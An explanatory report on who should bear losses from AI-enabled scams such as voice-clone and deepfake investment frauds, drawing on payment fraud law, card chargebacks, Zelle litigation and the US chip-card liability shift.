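# Liability for AI-enabled scams: lessons from payment fraud rules for platforms and AI providers

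## How AI-enabled scams pass through intermediaries, and what liability is meant to change

An AI-enabled scam is a fraud in which generated voice, video, images or text helps to deceive the victim. The stories scammers tell are mostly old. People phoned victims pretending to be a grandchild in trouble long before software could copy the grandchild's voice. Scammers still need other people's services to reach victims and move money, and now they also need them to make the fake material. The firms that supply these services are intermediaries: banks, phone networks, advertising platforms and, more recently, model providers, the companies that develop generative AI or sell access to it.

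The victim of a scam bears the loss at first, and the law determines whether any intermediary must share it. For decades, governments have used liability, a legal duty to pay for a loss, to shift payment fraud losses onto banks and merchants, hoping that firms that have to pay for fraud will also prevent it. Some are now trying this with platforms, and AI companies may be next. Whether it is reasonable to expect liability to prevent scams depends a lot on how much of a scam each firm can see.

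### A call from a "relative"

A woman gets a call from her daughter's number. The caller sounds like her daughter, is in tears, and asks for bail money within the hour. *Scamplified* (Winters, 2025), a report for the US advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, describes a victim who sent $1,500 after a similar call.

The scammer started with a few seconds of the daughter's speech, perhaps from a video she had posted, and knew who her mother was. A data broker, a company that trades in personal information, may have sold the scammer the family connection. The broker knows its customers and could refuse to sell to those it has not checked. The site that hosted the video could have done little, because all it saw was someone watching a public video.

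The scammer next uploads the sample to a voice-cloning service, types the lines and downloads the speech, so the model provider has the account, the payment details, the recording and the script. The provider cannot tell whose voice it is copying unless it demands proof of consent, and several providers barely do so, according to the Consumer Reports tests that Winters cites. If a script has a daughter begging for bail, a filter could hold it for review, though it might come from a radio play. The provider never learns whom the scammer calls. If the scammer instead runs a freely available model on a home computer, no firm sees anything at this step.

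The phone network doesn't monitor what is said on the call, but it can detect where the call entered the network. A call that arrives from abroad under a domestic mobile number is suspicious for that reason alone. The network could block it, remove the false number, or warn the victim's bank. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes a British scheme, Scams Signal, in which mobile networks send banks warning signals in real time.

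Then the mother opens her banking app. Her bank, the sending provider, sees the right customer using the right phone and password to pay an account she has never paid before. It knows her habits but did not hear the call. It can warn her, delay the payment or refuse it. The bank at the other end, the receiving provider, has different evidence. It may see, for example, that the account is three weeks old and that money leaves it minutes after arriving. Such accounts often belong to money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts. The receiving provider can freeze the money if it acts before the mule moves it.

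There is usually little time for any of this, since nearly two-thirds of scam victims send the money within 24 hours, according to a survey in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The mother could also have stopped the scam for free by hanging up and calling her daughter. Scammers presumably set deadlines to prevent this kind of check.

### A deepfake investment ad

Investment scams take longer and cost victims more. Winters describes a Texas woman who put in over $10,000 after seeing what looked and sounded like Elon Musk offering an investment on social media.

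The model provider can prevent this scam more easily than the one using the daughter's voice, because software can recognise a famous face. A rule against depicting Musk recommending a trading scheme is easy to write, but it will not apply to anyone using a model outside the provider's control.

The platform, meaning a service that carries other people's posts, messages or ads, probably has the most information about the scam. It holds the advertiser's account and payment details, the video, the link, the audience the advertiser picked, and the complaints. It could verify the advertiser before running the ad, compare the ad with known scams, or take it down at the first complaint. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that detection of fraudulent ads rose by 30% in a trial in which it shared intelligence with a major platform. UK Finance wants platforms to carry more of the cost, so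 it has reason to publicise such a result, but the trial suggests the platform had been missing ads that somebody else could identify. The platform also collects its fee whether or not the ad is fraudulent.

The scammers direct the victim from the ad to a messaging app, where supposed insiders swap tips, and then to a fake trading site that shows large profits. The messaging service may be unable to read encrypted messages, but it can detect a new account writing to hundreds of strangers. The company hosting the trading site can inspect the site's content.

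Banks have little evidence of a scam when the victim makes a payment. The first payment is often small, and by the time the amounts grow, the payee looks familiar to the bank. UK Finance counted 57,213 payments across 14,893 investment-scam cases in 2025, nearly four per case. Confirmation of payee, which checks that the name the customer typed matches the name on the account, does not help when the victim is paying the person she means to pay. UK Finance acknowledges that people who trust the payee tend to go ahead despite warnings.

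The victim often pays in cryptocurrency. She moves money from her bank to her own account at an exchange, and from there to a digital wallet that the scammers control. The bank sees a customer paying herself, while the exchange can compare the wallet's address with addresses from earlier complaints. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts investment-scam losses at $8.6 billion for 2025, of which $7.2 billion involved cryptocurrency. According to the report, these scams end with the site demanding taxes and fees when the victim tries to withdraw her profits, and the scammers then disappear with that money too.

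Winters calls this chain of services the "scam stack". The firm with the best evidence of a scam is often not the one moving the money. Data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, show the same split. Scams that began on social media had the largest total losses of any contact method, as PYMNTS reports, while The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* notes that the largest sums went out through bank payments. In Britain, too, most cases start on platforms and phone networks.

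### Who pays today

The law mostly allocates these losses according to whether the account holder approved the payment. An unauthorised payment is one she did not approve, such as a purchase with a stolen card. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the scammer deceives the victim into sending the money herself. Both of the scams above are APP scams.

Customers rarely lose money to unauthorised payments. UK Finance says banks refund almost all card-fraud cases. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 caps what a customer can lose on unauthorised electronic transfers from a bank account, but it offers no similar protection to someone who was deceived into making the transfer. Britain had no general legal duty to refund APP victims until October 2024, when it began to require refunds for many domestic transfers.

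The line between unauthorised fraud and authorised push payment (APP) scams can look arbitrary. Suppose a scammer clones a daughter's voice, asks her mother to read out a one-time passcode, and uses it to make a payment. That is ordinarily unauthorised fraud, and the bank will probably have to refund it. If the scammer instead persuades the mother to make the payment herself, it is an APP scam, and in most countries she bears the loss, even though the voice, the lie and the sum may be identical. The distinction has some logic, since a bank can strengthen its passwords more easily than its customers' judgment. But it dates from a time when the main threat was a thief getting into the account, and scammers have since learned to get customers to make the payments themselves.

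In the UK, banks and other payment firms lost £703.4 million to unauthorised fraud in 2025, and authorised push payment (APP) scams took another £576.4 million. Victims of APP scams got back £354.3 million, about 61%, which left them £222 million short. In the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), APP losses rose 22% on the year before to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million. Victims got back 65% of the APP money. APP scams, for which victims have weaker protection, grew from 35% of UK payment-fraud losses in 2020 to 48% in the first half of 2026.

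### How much money, and how much of it is AI

American totals are larger and less precise. The FTC told Congress that consumers filed 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from over $12 billion in 2024. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion and imposter scams for $3.5 billion. The FBI counted about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI's total includes crimes against businesses. Adding the two totals would probably count some victims twice, because the FTC draws on other agencies' data.

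Both figures are undercounts, but the size of the shortfall is close to guesswork. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) cites an FTC estimate of $196 billion for a single year, which assumes that between 2% and 6.7% of victims report. *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), testimony to a US Senate committee by Winters, whose organisation is suing Meta over scam ads, puts true losses at 7 to 25 times the reported figure. The same testimony gives a total of "up to" $148 billion, which is inconsistent with the top of that range because it is only about seven times the FBI's number.

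AI's share of scam losses is even harder to measure. The FBI attached an "AI related" label to 22,364 complaints from 2025, with losses of $893 million, a little over 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of that. Calls from a fake relative in distress, which get most of the press coverage, accounted for just over $5 million. These are the best official figures available, but they can overstate or understate AI's role.

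The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A victim who never suspected that the voice was synthetic will not mention it, and the better the fake, the less likely she is to suspect. Winters notes that many fraudulent schemes promise an AI that trades cryptocurrency for the investor, and a complaint about one of those mentions AI even if a person wrote the whole pitch. The FBI says the gap between $632 million and its $8.6 billion total for investment scams demonstrates that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because it would be the same if AI had played no part in the other $8 billion. The bureau's tables for older victims also show no AI figures before 2025, so there is no trend to examine yet.

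British data give little indication of how many scams use AI. UK Finance sorts APP scams into eight types by the story the scammer told (purchase, investment, romance and so on), not by the tools used. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) quotes UK Finance as saying that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry". Santander UK (2026) gives some indication of the scale of family impersonation scams. It put its customers' losses to "Hi Dad" scams at £160,000 in the first half of 2026, against about £36 million for all the scams it tracked. Many "Hi Dad" scams are plain text messages with no cloned voice.

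Liability depends on whether a scam would have worked without AI, and even perfect labels of which scams used AI would not show that. A model provider that made a scam slightly more fluent has caused less harm than one that made it possible. Any rule charging AI companies for their share of losses would need an estimate of how much of those losses AI caused, which nobody currently has.

### Why move the loss at all

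Holding scammers liable rarely works in practice, though they are the obvious people to charge. The FBI traces much cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour, and a US court order is unlikely to affect them. In a 1986 article, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called the general difficulty the judgment-proof problem. Liability does not deter people who cannot pay, and the same is true of people no court can reach.

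An intermediary that bears none of the loss from a scam has little financial reason to prevent it, because prevention costs the firm money and annoys honest customers, while the benefit goes to others. Economists call such a loss an external cost. Liability is one way to make the firm internalise that cost, which means bearing it and so taking it into account.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi gave the standard answer to the question of who should bear a loss. It should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", even if another party is more to blame. If a bank can stop a payment for pennies and the victim could stop it only by distrusting what sounds like her daughter's voice, the bank should pay. Calabresi treated spreading losses as a separate goal, though it is easily confused with prevention. A bank can spread a £10,000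 loss over millions of customers, while a pensioner would have to bear it alone, so refunds may be worth having even if they prevent no fraud.

A firm's share of scam losses affects whether it will pay to prevent them. In a hypothetical example, scams through one channel cost victims £10 million a year, and a firm could cut those losses by £4 million with a control that costs £2 million a year. The control would leave society £2 million a year better off, but the firm counts only its own savings.

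| Share of losses the firm bears | Saving to the firm | Cost of the control | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £4m | £2m | Buys it |
| Half | £2m | £2m | Indifferent |
| A quarter | £1m | £2m | Declines |
| None | £0 | £2m | Declines |

The firm buys the control when its share of the losses is greater than the control's cost divided by the losses it prevents, here £2 million divided by £4 million, or one half. The £10 million total does not affect this threshold. If the control cost £200,000 and prevented the same losses, any firm with more than a 5% share would gain by buying it. A modest share of liability can therefore be enough to make firms buy cheap and obvious controls, but not expensive ones.

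### When two firms must both act

Preventing scams often requires more than one firm to act. A warning from a phone network, for example, helps only if the network sends it and the bank acts on it. Suppose the same control now has two halves, one at a platform and one at a bank. Each half costs £1 million, and the control does nothing unless both are in place.

If the bank bears all the losses, the platform has no financial reason to spend its £1 million. The bank's half of the spending would prevent nothing on its own, so the bank does not spend either, and the £4 million of avoidable losses continues. Making one firm fully liable, which worked in the table, therefore prevents none of these losses. The bank could pay for the platform's half as well and still come out £2 million ahead, but it would have to make such deals with every platform and phone network its customers use, and then check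 that they did the work.

Splitting the losses evenly is better. Each firm would save £2 million by spending £1 million, provided the other spends its £1 million too. But spending alone would save a firm nothing, so if either expects the other to hold back, both may wait. The split must also leave each firm with more than a quarter of the losses. If the bank bore 80% and the platform 20%, the platform would save only £800,000 by spending £1 million, so it would refuse and the scheme would fail.

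So far the firms have faced strict liability, which means they pay their share however careful they were. The main alternative is negligence, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell compared the two in a 1980 article, "Strict Liability versus Negligence", and in later work on accidents that several parties could each help to prevent. Negligence has an advantage in the two-firm case. Suppose the law requires each firm to install its half, and makes a firm that hasn't done so pay for the losses. If the bank complies, the platform must either spend £1 million or pay £10 million. The platform doesn't need to wait for the bank, because if the bank fails to comply, the bank pays. Negligence can make each firm liable for the whole loss if it lapses, whereas strict shares have to add up to 100%, which weakens each firm's incentive.

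The drawback of a negligence rule is that once both firms comply, victims bear the remaining £6 million. Someone also has to specify which controls count as reasonable care and update them as scams change. Under strict liability, firms bear the remaining £6 million themselves, so they have a reason to look for new controls, including ones no regulator has identified. Shavell's other argument for strict liability is that it gives firms a reason to limit how much of a risky activity they undertake. A platform that has met its duty of care can sell as many risky ads as it likes, but if it had to pay for the resulting scams, it might turn some advertisers away.

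### Careless victims and moving scammers

A common objection to refunding scam victims is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when they don't bear the loss. If the bank will refund the money, a parent has less financial reason to ring their daughter back and check that a call asking for it really came from her. This matters because victims can sometimes take precautions more easily than anyone else. The usual remedies are to leave victims with a small part of the loss or to refuse refunds to those who were grossly careless. A related objection is that people who were never deceived will make false claims.

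The strength of this moral hazard depends on whether victims were weighing risks to begin with, and in many scams they seem not to have been. The FTC (2026) reports that some of the costliest imposter scams start with a fake security alert and persuade people to move their money to "protect" it. These victims think they are being careful. In a policy brief on deepfake fraud, Schiffrin and Marwick argue for shifting responsibility from individuals to institutions because individual vigilance is a poor defence against deception on an industrial scale. Their argument is weaker for purchase scams, where a buyer may knowingly take a chance on a suspiciously cheap phone. Moral hazard also affects firms, since a platform has less reason to worry about scam ads when banks refund the people who clicked on them.

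The other objection is displacement, the movement of fraud to victims, channels or tools that a rule does not cover. In the earlier example, a single firm spends £2 million on a control that cuts covered losses by £4 million. If £3 million of those losses reappear on a channel outside the rule, society has spent £2 million to save £1 million. The control is still worthwhile for the firm, because someone else bears the £3 million loss.

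There are hints of this in Britain. UK Finance figures show that between 2024 and 2025, APP losses through international payments rose 40% to £69.6 million, and the number of scam payments between accounts at the same bank more than tripled. Which? (2026), the consumer association, points out that the refund rules cover neither. Yet losses through Faster Payments, the domestic transfer system that the rules do cover, rose too, by 20%, which was a far larger increase in pounds.

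Evaluating a rule that shifts fraud losses onto firms therefore means asking whether the firms invested in prevention, whether fraud fell, and where it went. Spending on refunds does not count as investment in prevention, because firms may simply treat refunds as a cost of doing business. A fall in fraud means little without a comparison, such as the amount of spending on the same channel or the trend in a country without the rule. The last question is the hardest to answer, because most fraud statistics cover only one payment system or one country and can miss a scammer who switches from bank transfers to gift cards.

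## Card chargebacks and the legal cap on cardholders' losses

Payment cards provide the longest record of what happens when the law limits customers' fraud losses. Congress capped credit-card holders' losses in 1970 and debit-card holders' losses in 1978. Banks and merchants have disputed who should bear the remaining losses ever since, mostly under rules that card networks such as Visa and Mastercard wrote.

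### What a cardholder can lose

A US credit-card holder can lose at most $50 to unauthorised use, however late she reports it. Debit cards come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the limit depends on how quickly the customer reports the loss or theft. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out three tiers. A customer who tells her bank within two business days of learning that her card is missing can lose up to $50. If she takes longer, the limit rises to $500. If she still has not reported the problem 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised payment, her liability for later thefts is unlimited, provided the bank establishes that an earlier report would have prevented them.

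In Benton's worked example, a thief takes a card on Monday, and the owner notices that day but waits until Friday to report it. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner can owe $500, with $50 from the first payment and $450 from the second. If the thief had spent the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the owner could owe only $150, because a prompt report would have prevented only the $100 payment.

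A customer's carelessness before a theft does not raise her liability under Regulation E. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the example of a customer who writes her PIN on the card, which may be negligent under state law. The rule gives up some deterrence of carelessness, but it avoids disputes over who was careless. It still gives the customer a reason to report the theft quickly, which takes almost no effort and which nobody else can do for her.

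These are maximums, as America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* points out, and most customers pay less. Benton notes that the card networks' own terms generally reduce a debit-card customer's liability to zero, with some exclusions. The networks presumably value customers' confidence in cards more than any extra care a $50 loss would encourage. But federal examiners still find some banks that fail to apply the limits properly, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

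### How a disputed payment moves through the system

The legal cap determines how much the customer pays. Card networks settle who pays the rest through the chargeback, which reverses the card payment and takes the money back from the merchant. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes the steps in this process.

Suppose someone uses a stolen card number to buy a $400 phone online. The cardholder spots the payment and disputes it with the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. If the issuer finds that the card network's rules make the merchant liable, it sends a chargeback to the network, which screens it and forwards it to the processor, the firm that handles the merchant's card payments. The processor returns the $400 to the issuer out of the merchant's account. If the rules don't make the merchant liable,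 the issuer bears the loss.

The merchant can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery to the cardholder's address. A contested claim goes back through the processor and the network to the issuer, which can concede or continue the dispute. If neither side concedes, the network arbitrates. Some disputes take more than a year.

Merchants' success in disputing chargebacks seems to depend on what they sell. Hayashi and colleagues report that in the year to September 2014, department and clothing stores recovered nearly half the value of their online fraud chargebacks, while restaurants recovered about 2%. Stores that ship goods can use delivery records as evidence, but restaurants usually have much less evidence to offer.

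If a merchant goes bankrupt, the processor generally has to cover the chargebacks, so it vets merchants and may hold back some of their revenue. Most proposals to make platforms liable for scams include no equivalent firm that has agreed in advance to pay if the party that let the fraud through cannot.

### Who ends up paying

Issuers generally bear fraud losses in shops and merchants bear them online, but since 2015 a shop without a chip reader has had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit copies of chip cards. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* shows how losses are divided overall for debit and prepaid cards from large US issuers. Each loss column below is a party's share of losses multiplied by the overall fraud rate, in basis points (cents per $100 spent).

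| Who bore the loss | Share, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Loss, 2011 | Loss, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% | about 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 7.8 | 17.6 |

Issuers' share of fraud losses halved, but their losses per dollar of spending barely changed. Merchants' losses roughly tripled. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the rise in merchants' share to the growth of online shopping, where they bore 65.1% of fraud losses in 2023. Making merchants liable for online fraud did not stop it from growing, though it might have grown faster if someone else had been liable.

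Cardholders' 21.8% share of losses is hard to reconcile with a $50 cap and a promise of zero liability. Prepaid cards partly explain it. Their fraud rate was 312.6 basis points in 2023, and cardholders bore 56.3% of the losses on them. One reason may be that Regulation E gives prepaid cardholders weaker protection when the issuer has not identified them. But prepaid cards cannot fully explain the share, because it rose for every type of fraud and every type of card, and cardholders bore 30.7% of counterfeit losses.

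Merchants also fund some of the issuers' share of fraud losses through the fee they pay issuers on each debit payment. For large issuers, the Federal Reserve caps this fee at 21 cents plus 5 basis points of the payment's value. It added the 5 basis points to cover fraud losses, and they roughly match what issuers lose. An issuer still gains by preventing fraud, because its fee does not shrink when its losses do.

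### Rewards for preventing online fraud

An online merchant can move the loss back to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, a system that Visa introduced in 2001 and other networks adopted. At checkout, the merchant sends the issuer details of the purchase and the customer's device. The issuer can approve the customer using these details or ask for further proof of identity, such as a one-time code or a tap in her banking app. The issuer generally bears the loss if it confirms her identity and the payment still turns out to be fraudulent. This is called a liability shift, a rule that moves fraud losses to a party that has not adopted a given safeguard or, as here, away from one that has.

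Some customers give up when they see the extra step, so many US merchants have preferred to accept some fraud. European law requires two-factor checks on many online payments, so merchants there have less choice.

In a 2010 paper subtitled "How Not to Design Authentication", Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson argued that the early version of 3-D Secure was poor security, but had spread to hundreds of millions of accounts because it suited banks and merchants. Rival systems with better technology had failed to catch on. A weakness of liability shifts is that they reward a firm for adopting the named safeguard, whether or not it is a good one. 3-D Secure also doesn't help much when a scammer has persuaded the customer to approve the payment.

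The networks also run programmes that monitor each merchant's fraud reports and disputes. When these pass a threshold, typically around 1% or 2% of transactions, the network charges the merchant's processor escalating fees, which the processor usually passes on to the merchant. A merchant that stays above the threshold can lose the ability to take cards. These penalties may matter more than individual chargebacks to a shop near the threshold, but they give a shop far below it no added reason to improve, although it still pays for each fraud.

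### Did the cap change what banks bought?

Caps on customers' losses should make issuers spend more on detection, because issuers keep much of the money saved by preventing fraud. Early fraud-scoring software is the usual example of this spending. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* (around 1993) reports that Mellon Bank's old system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. The bank had up to 1,000 alerts to investigate each day, and staff made about 150 calls a day and found one fraud a week.

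Mellon then bought a neural network, software that learns from past examples, to score transactions by their risk of fraud. Alerts fell to about 400 accounts a day, and staff found four frauds a day from about 120 calls. Mellon expected its fraud losses for the year to fall by 40%. A rival product, Falcon, cost between $250,000 and $2 million. Its maker and bank officials who used such systems said the systems typically paid for themselves within a year.

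American Banker's *HNC Updates Falcon Card Fraud System* reports that the Falcon fraud system spread to 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers. FICO's *Payment Fraud, Then and Now* puts fraud losses on US credit-card payments at 18 basis points in 1992 and 5.2 in 2012. Even FICO, which sells Falcon, says the drop had many causes.

Issuers would probably have been slower to buy these systems if customers had been paying for the fraud. But the $50 cap was already more than 20 years old when Mellon bought its system, and it was the technology that changed in the early 1990s. There is also no group of similar issuers without liability to compare with. The figures come from firms that were selling the software or had just bought it.

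Recent data also leave the effect of liability unclear. The Federal Reserve found that 26.3% of large debit issuers spent a cent or less per transaction on fraud prevention in 2023, down from 42.0% in 2021, so spending is rising. Liability for losses might explain the increase, but so might the rule that lets issuers charge merchants an extra cent per transaction if they meet the Federal Reserve's fraud-prevention standards.

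### Cash machines in America and Britain

The best-known attempt to compare banks under different rules is *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. He looked at customers who denied making a withdrawal that appeared on their account. In the United States, the bank had to refund them unless it could prove they were cheating. Anderson traces this rule to *Judd v Citibank*, in which a judge ruled that the bank could not simply claim its systems were infallible, because that put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer, Dorothy Judd. But Congress had already placed the burden on banks in the 1978 act.

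British banks claimed to be infallible. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. In one case Anderson describes, a bank clerk issued an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her, and the thefts came to light only because the clerk had an attack of conscience. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes a policeman who disputed six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. He was convicted but later won his appeal.

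In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson found that American banks spent less on security than British banks, although a simple theory of liability predicts that they would spend more. British banks bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks used software. Anderson concluded that the British hardware served mainly to help banks win disputes with customers, and that American banks saw little point in buying it because they could not win disputes that way.

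*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001), a paper that helped to found the economics of security, gives the most quoted version of the comparison between British and American banks. It argues that British banks, shielded from complaints, became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security, spent it better and had much less fraud. Anderson noticed the difference well before he could explain it. In *Security Economics* (2012), he recalls that the lower American spending still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that the cause was moral hazard among the banks rather than their customers.

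The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature, while advising customers who were suing British banks. These methods are good for learning how frauds happen, but they cannot separate the effect of the burden of proof from other differences between the two banking systems. If Anderson is right, security budgets are also a poor measure of whether liability works, because a bank can spend heavily on equipment it uses mainly to blame customers.

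### What the protection costs

Anderson reports that American banks, which had to refund everyone who complained, lost only about $15,000 a year each to customers' false claims. British bankers predicted a great many false claims if they had to do the same. The $15,000 figure is more than 30 years old and covers cash machines, where a bank could install a camera.

Online shopping makes false claims easier. A customer can buy a coat, keep it and tell her card issuer that she never ordered it. Merchants call this friendly fraud, and nobody measures it well because successful false claims are counted as ordinary fraud. Since 2023, Visa has let merchants win some of these disputes by showing earlier, undisputed purchases with matching details, such as the same device and delivery address.

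In a genuine fraud, the merchant loses both the goods and the payment, and usually pays a chargeback fee. Many merchants refund customers directly rather than go through a chargeback. Hayashi and colleagues cite an industry survey in which such refunds rose from 57% of online merchants' fraud losses in 2012 to 72% in 2015. On these figures, chargeback statistics would miss most of online merchants' fraud losses.

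Fraud controls also hurt honest customers when banks block their cards by mistake. Mellon's new software cut the time a flagged account could stay blocked before an investigator picked it up from 11 days to two, but the bank still made about 30 calls for every fraud it found. An issuer that wrongly declines a payment loses a small fee and perhaps some goodwill, while the merchant can lose the whole sale. Making issuers liable for more fraud gives them a reason to decline more payments, and others bear most of the resulting cost.

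### Refund first, argue later

European law is harder on careless customers than Regulation E, since grossly negligent customers can be liable for the whole loss. On 15 October 2026, the EU's highest court ruled on who holds the money during a dispute.

*Payment services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on case C-70/25, describes a Polish woman who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the fraudster used them to take about €700. She told her bank the next day, but it refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent.

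The court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, as long as the customer reports it without undue delay. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. The bank can claim the money back afterwards only if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent.

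Few customers would sue a bank over €700, and few banks would sue a customer over it, so whoever holds the money at the start will often keep it. The ruling should therefore make banks bear more of the losses from phishing, although it is too recent for any effect to show in fraud figures. The ruling does not help customers who make the payment themselves.

### When the victim sends the money

American law generally has the same limit (National Law Review, *Compensating Victims of Deep Fake Fraud*, 2026), so a mother who sends bail money to a scammer using a cloned voice usually has no claim against her bank.

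Much of the argument over this gap concerns Zelle, a service for sending money between US bank accounts. Seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. Zelle says that its rules go further than Regulation E and require banks to refund victims of "eligible" impostor scams, even when the victim authorised the payment. The mother above could get a refund under these rules if her case qualifies. The rules would not cover an investment scam without impersonation.

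Payment Expert's *Zelle's $1bn fraud lawsuit proceeds* (2026) reports that Zelle puts fraud and scams at 0.02% of its transactions. This is lower than the 0.12% that the Federal Reserve found in 2023 for debit payments over the networks that carry most of them, but the gap may partly reflect differences in reporting. A cardholder who reports fraud will probably get her money back, while a scam victim who expects nothing has less reason to report. A share of transactions also doesn't show how much each victim lost.

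The CFPB sued Early Warning Services and three of its owner banks, then dropped the case in March 2025 after the change of administration. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed a similar suit under state law that August (Fortune, 2025). She alleges that missing safeguards let fraudsters steal more than $1 billion. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in February 2026 (Law360, *The People of The State of New York v. Early Warning Services*, 2025). The American Bankers Association then urged the state court to dismiss it (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging N.Y. Supreme Court to dismiss Zelle lawsuit*, 2026).

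On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond let most of New York Attorney General Letitia James's fraud case against Zelle go ahead. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) stresses that she had to assume the allegations were true and did not decide whether the company broke the law. But she rejected Zelle's argument that it only runs a network and cannot be held liable for other people's crimes. Zelle plans to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (2026). Weeks earlier, Payment Expert reports, Block had agreed to pay $45 million after James pursued its payment service, Cash App.

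James's theory is closer to negligence than to a duty to refund. She argues that Early Warning Services knew about the scams, left out reasonable safeguards and advertised Zelle as safe anyway. If she wins, other payment networks will have a reason to add safeguards and avoid overstating their safety, but a network that did both could still leave victims with their losses.

Zelle replied that the attorney general wants to give criminals "a blueprint for guaranteed payouts", and that this would lead to more scams. British bankers made a similar prediction about cash-machine refunds, but American experience did not support it. The worry is more serious for Zelle payments, because a false claimant could send money to an accomplice and then ask the bank to replace it. Britain's mandatory refunds for many authorised payments are a better test of Zelle's prediction than the history of cards.

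The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, would have closed the gap by extending the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that victims make because of fraud and splitting the cost between the sending and receiving banks. It lapsed when that Congress ended. The TRAPS Act, a much more modest Senate bill from 2025, would set up a task force on payment scams. As of June 2026, there was "not much hope for US victims" of getting their money back, according to National Law Review.

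## The 2015 chip-card liability shift in the United States

On 1 October 2015, the main American card networks began making shops without chip readers pay for counterfeit-card fraud that issuers had covered. No law required the change. By 2022, nearly nine in ten credit and ordinary debit payments in American shops used a chip, but counterfeiting continued.

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment. A thief can copy the data with a device hidden in a card reader, or steal it with malicious software on a shop's tills, and then write it onto a blank card. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card. For each payment it uses the key to compute a fresh code, which the issuer checks before approving. A thief who records the code can't reuse it or work out the next one. According to Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, a leaflet for merchants, this makes it "virtually impossible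 to counterfeit cards". (EMV stands for Europay, Mastercard and Visa.)

That is roughly true of the chip, but American chip cards kept their magnetic stripes so that customers could use them in shops without chip readers. The chip also doesn't verify who is holding the card, which is why many countries require a PIN as well. It doesn't protect online purchases either, because the customer only types in the card number.

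The United States adopted chip cards late. French banks had all issued them by 1994, and Britain switched between 2002 and 2006. *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (Alter and Neumann, 2015), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimated that the American switch would involve 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals. A chip card could cost ten times as much to make as a magnetic-stripe card. Fraud took only about $10 of every $10,000 spent on credit and signature debit cards, and the industry had mostly accepted it as a cost of doing business.

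### Who pays for a counterfeit card

The U.S. Payments Forum, an industry body, sets out the basic rule for counterfeit fraud in shops in its guide *Understanding the U.S. EMV Liability Shifts* (2017).

| Who has adopted chips | Card | Terminal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |
| Merchant only | Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer |
| Issuer only | Has a chip | Stripe only | Merchant |
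| Both | Has a chip | Reads chips | Issuer |

The shift changed who bore the loss only in the third row, because issuers already paid in the other three. The networks nonetheless presented it as moving the loss to whichever side had fallen behind in adopting chip technology.

The liability shift alone gave both issuers and merchants a reason to adopt chips. Chip cards need chip readers, so each side might otherwise have waited for the other to invest. But under the new rule, an issuer that added chips benefited whether or not merchants bought readers. If a shop had a reader, most counterfeit cards would fail there, and if it didn't, the shop would pay for the fraud. Once customers were carrying chip cards, every shop without a reader faced a new cost that it could remove by buying one.

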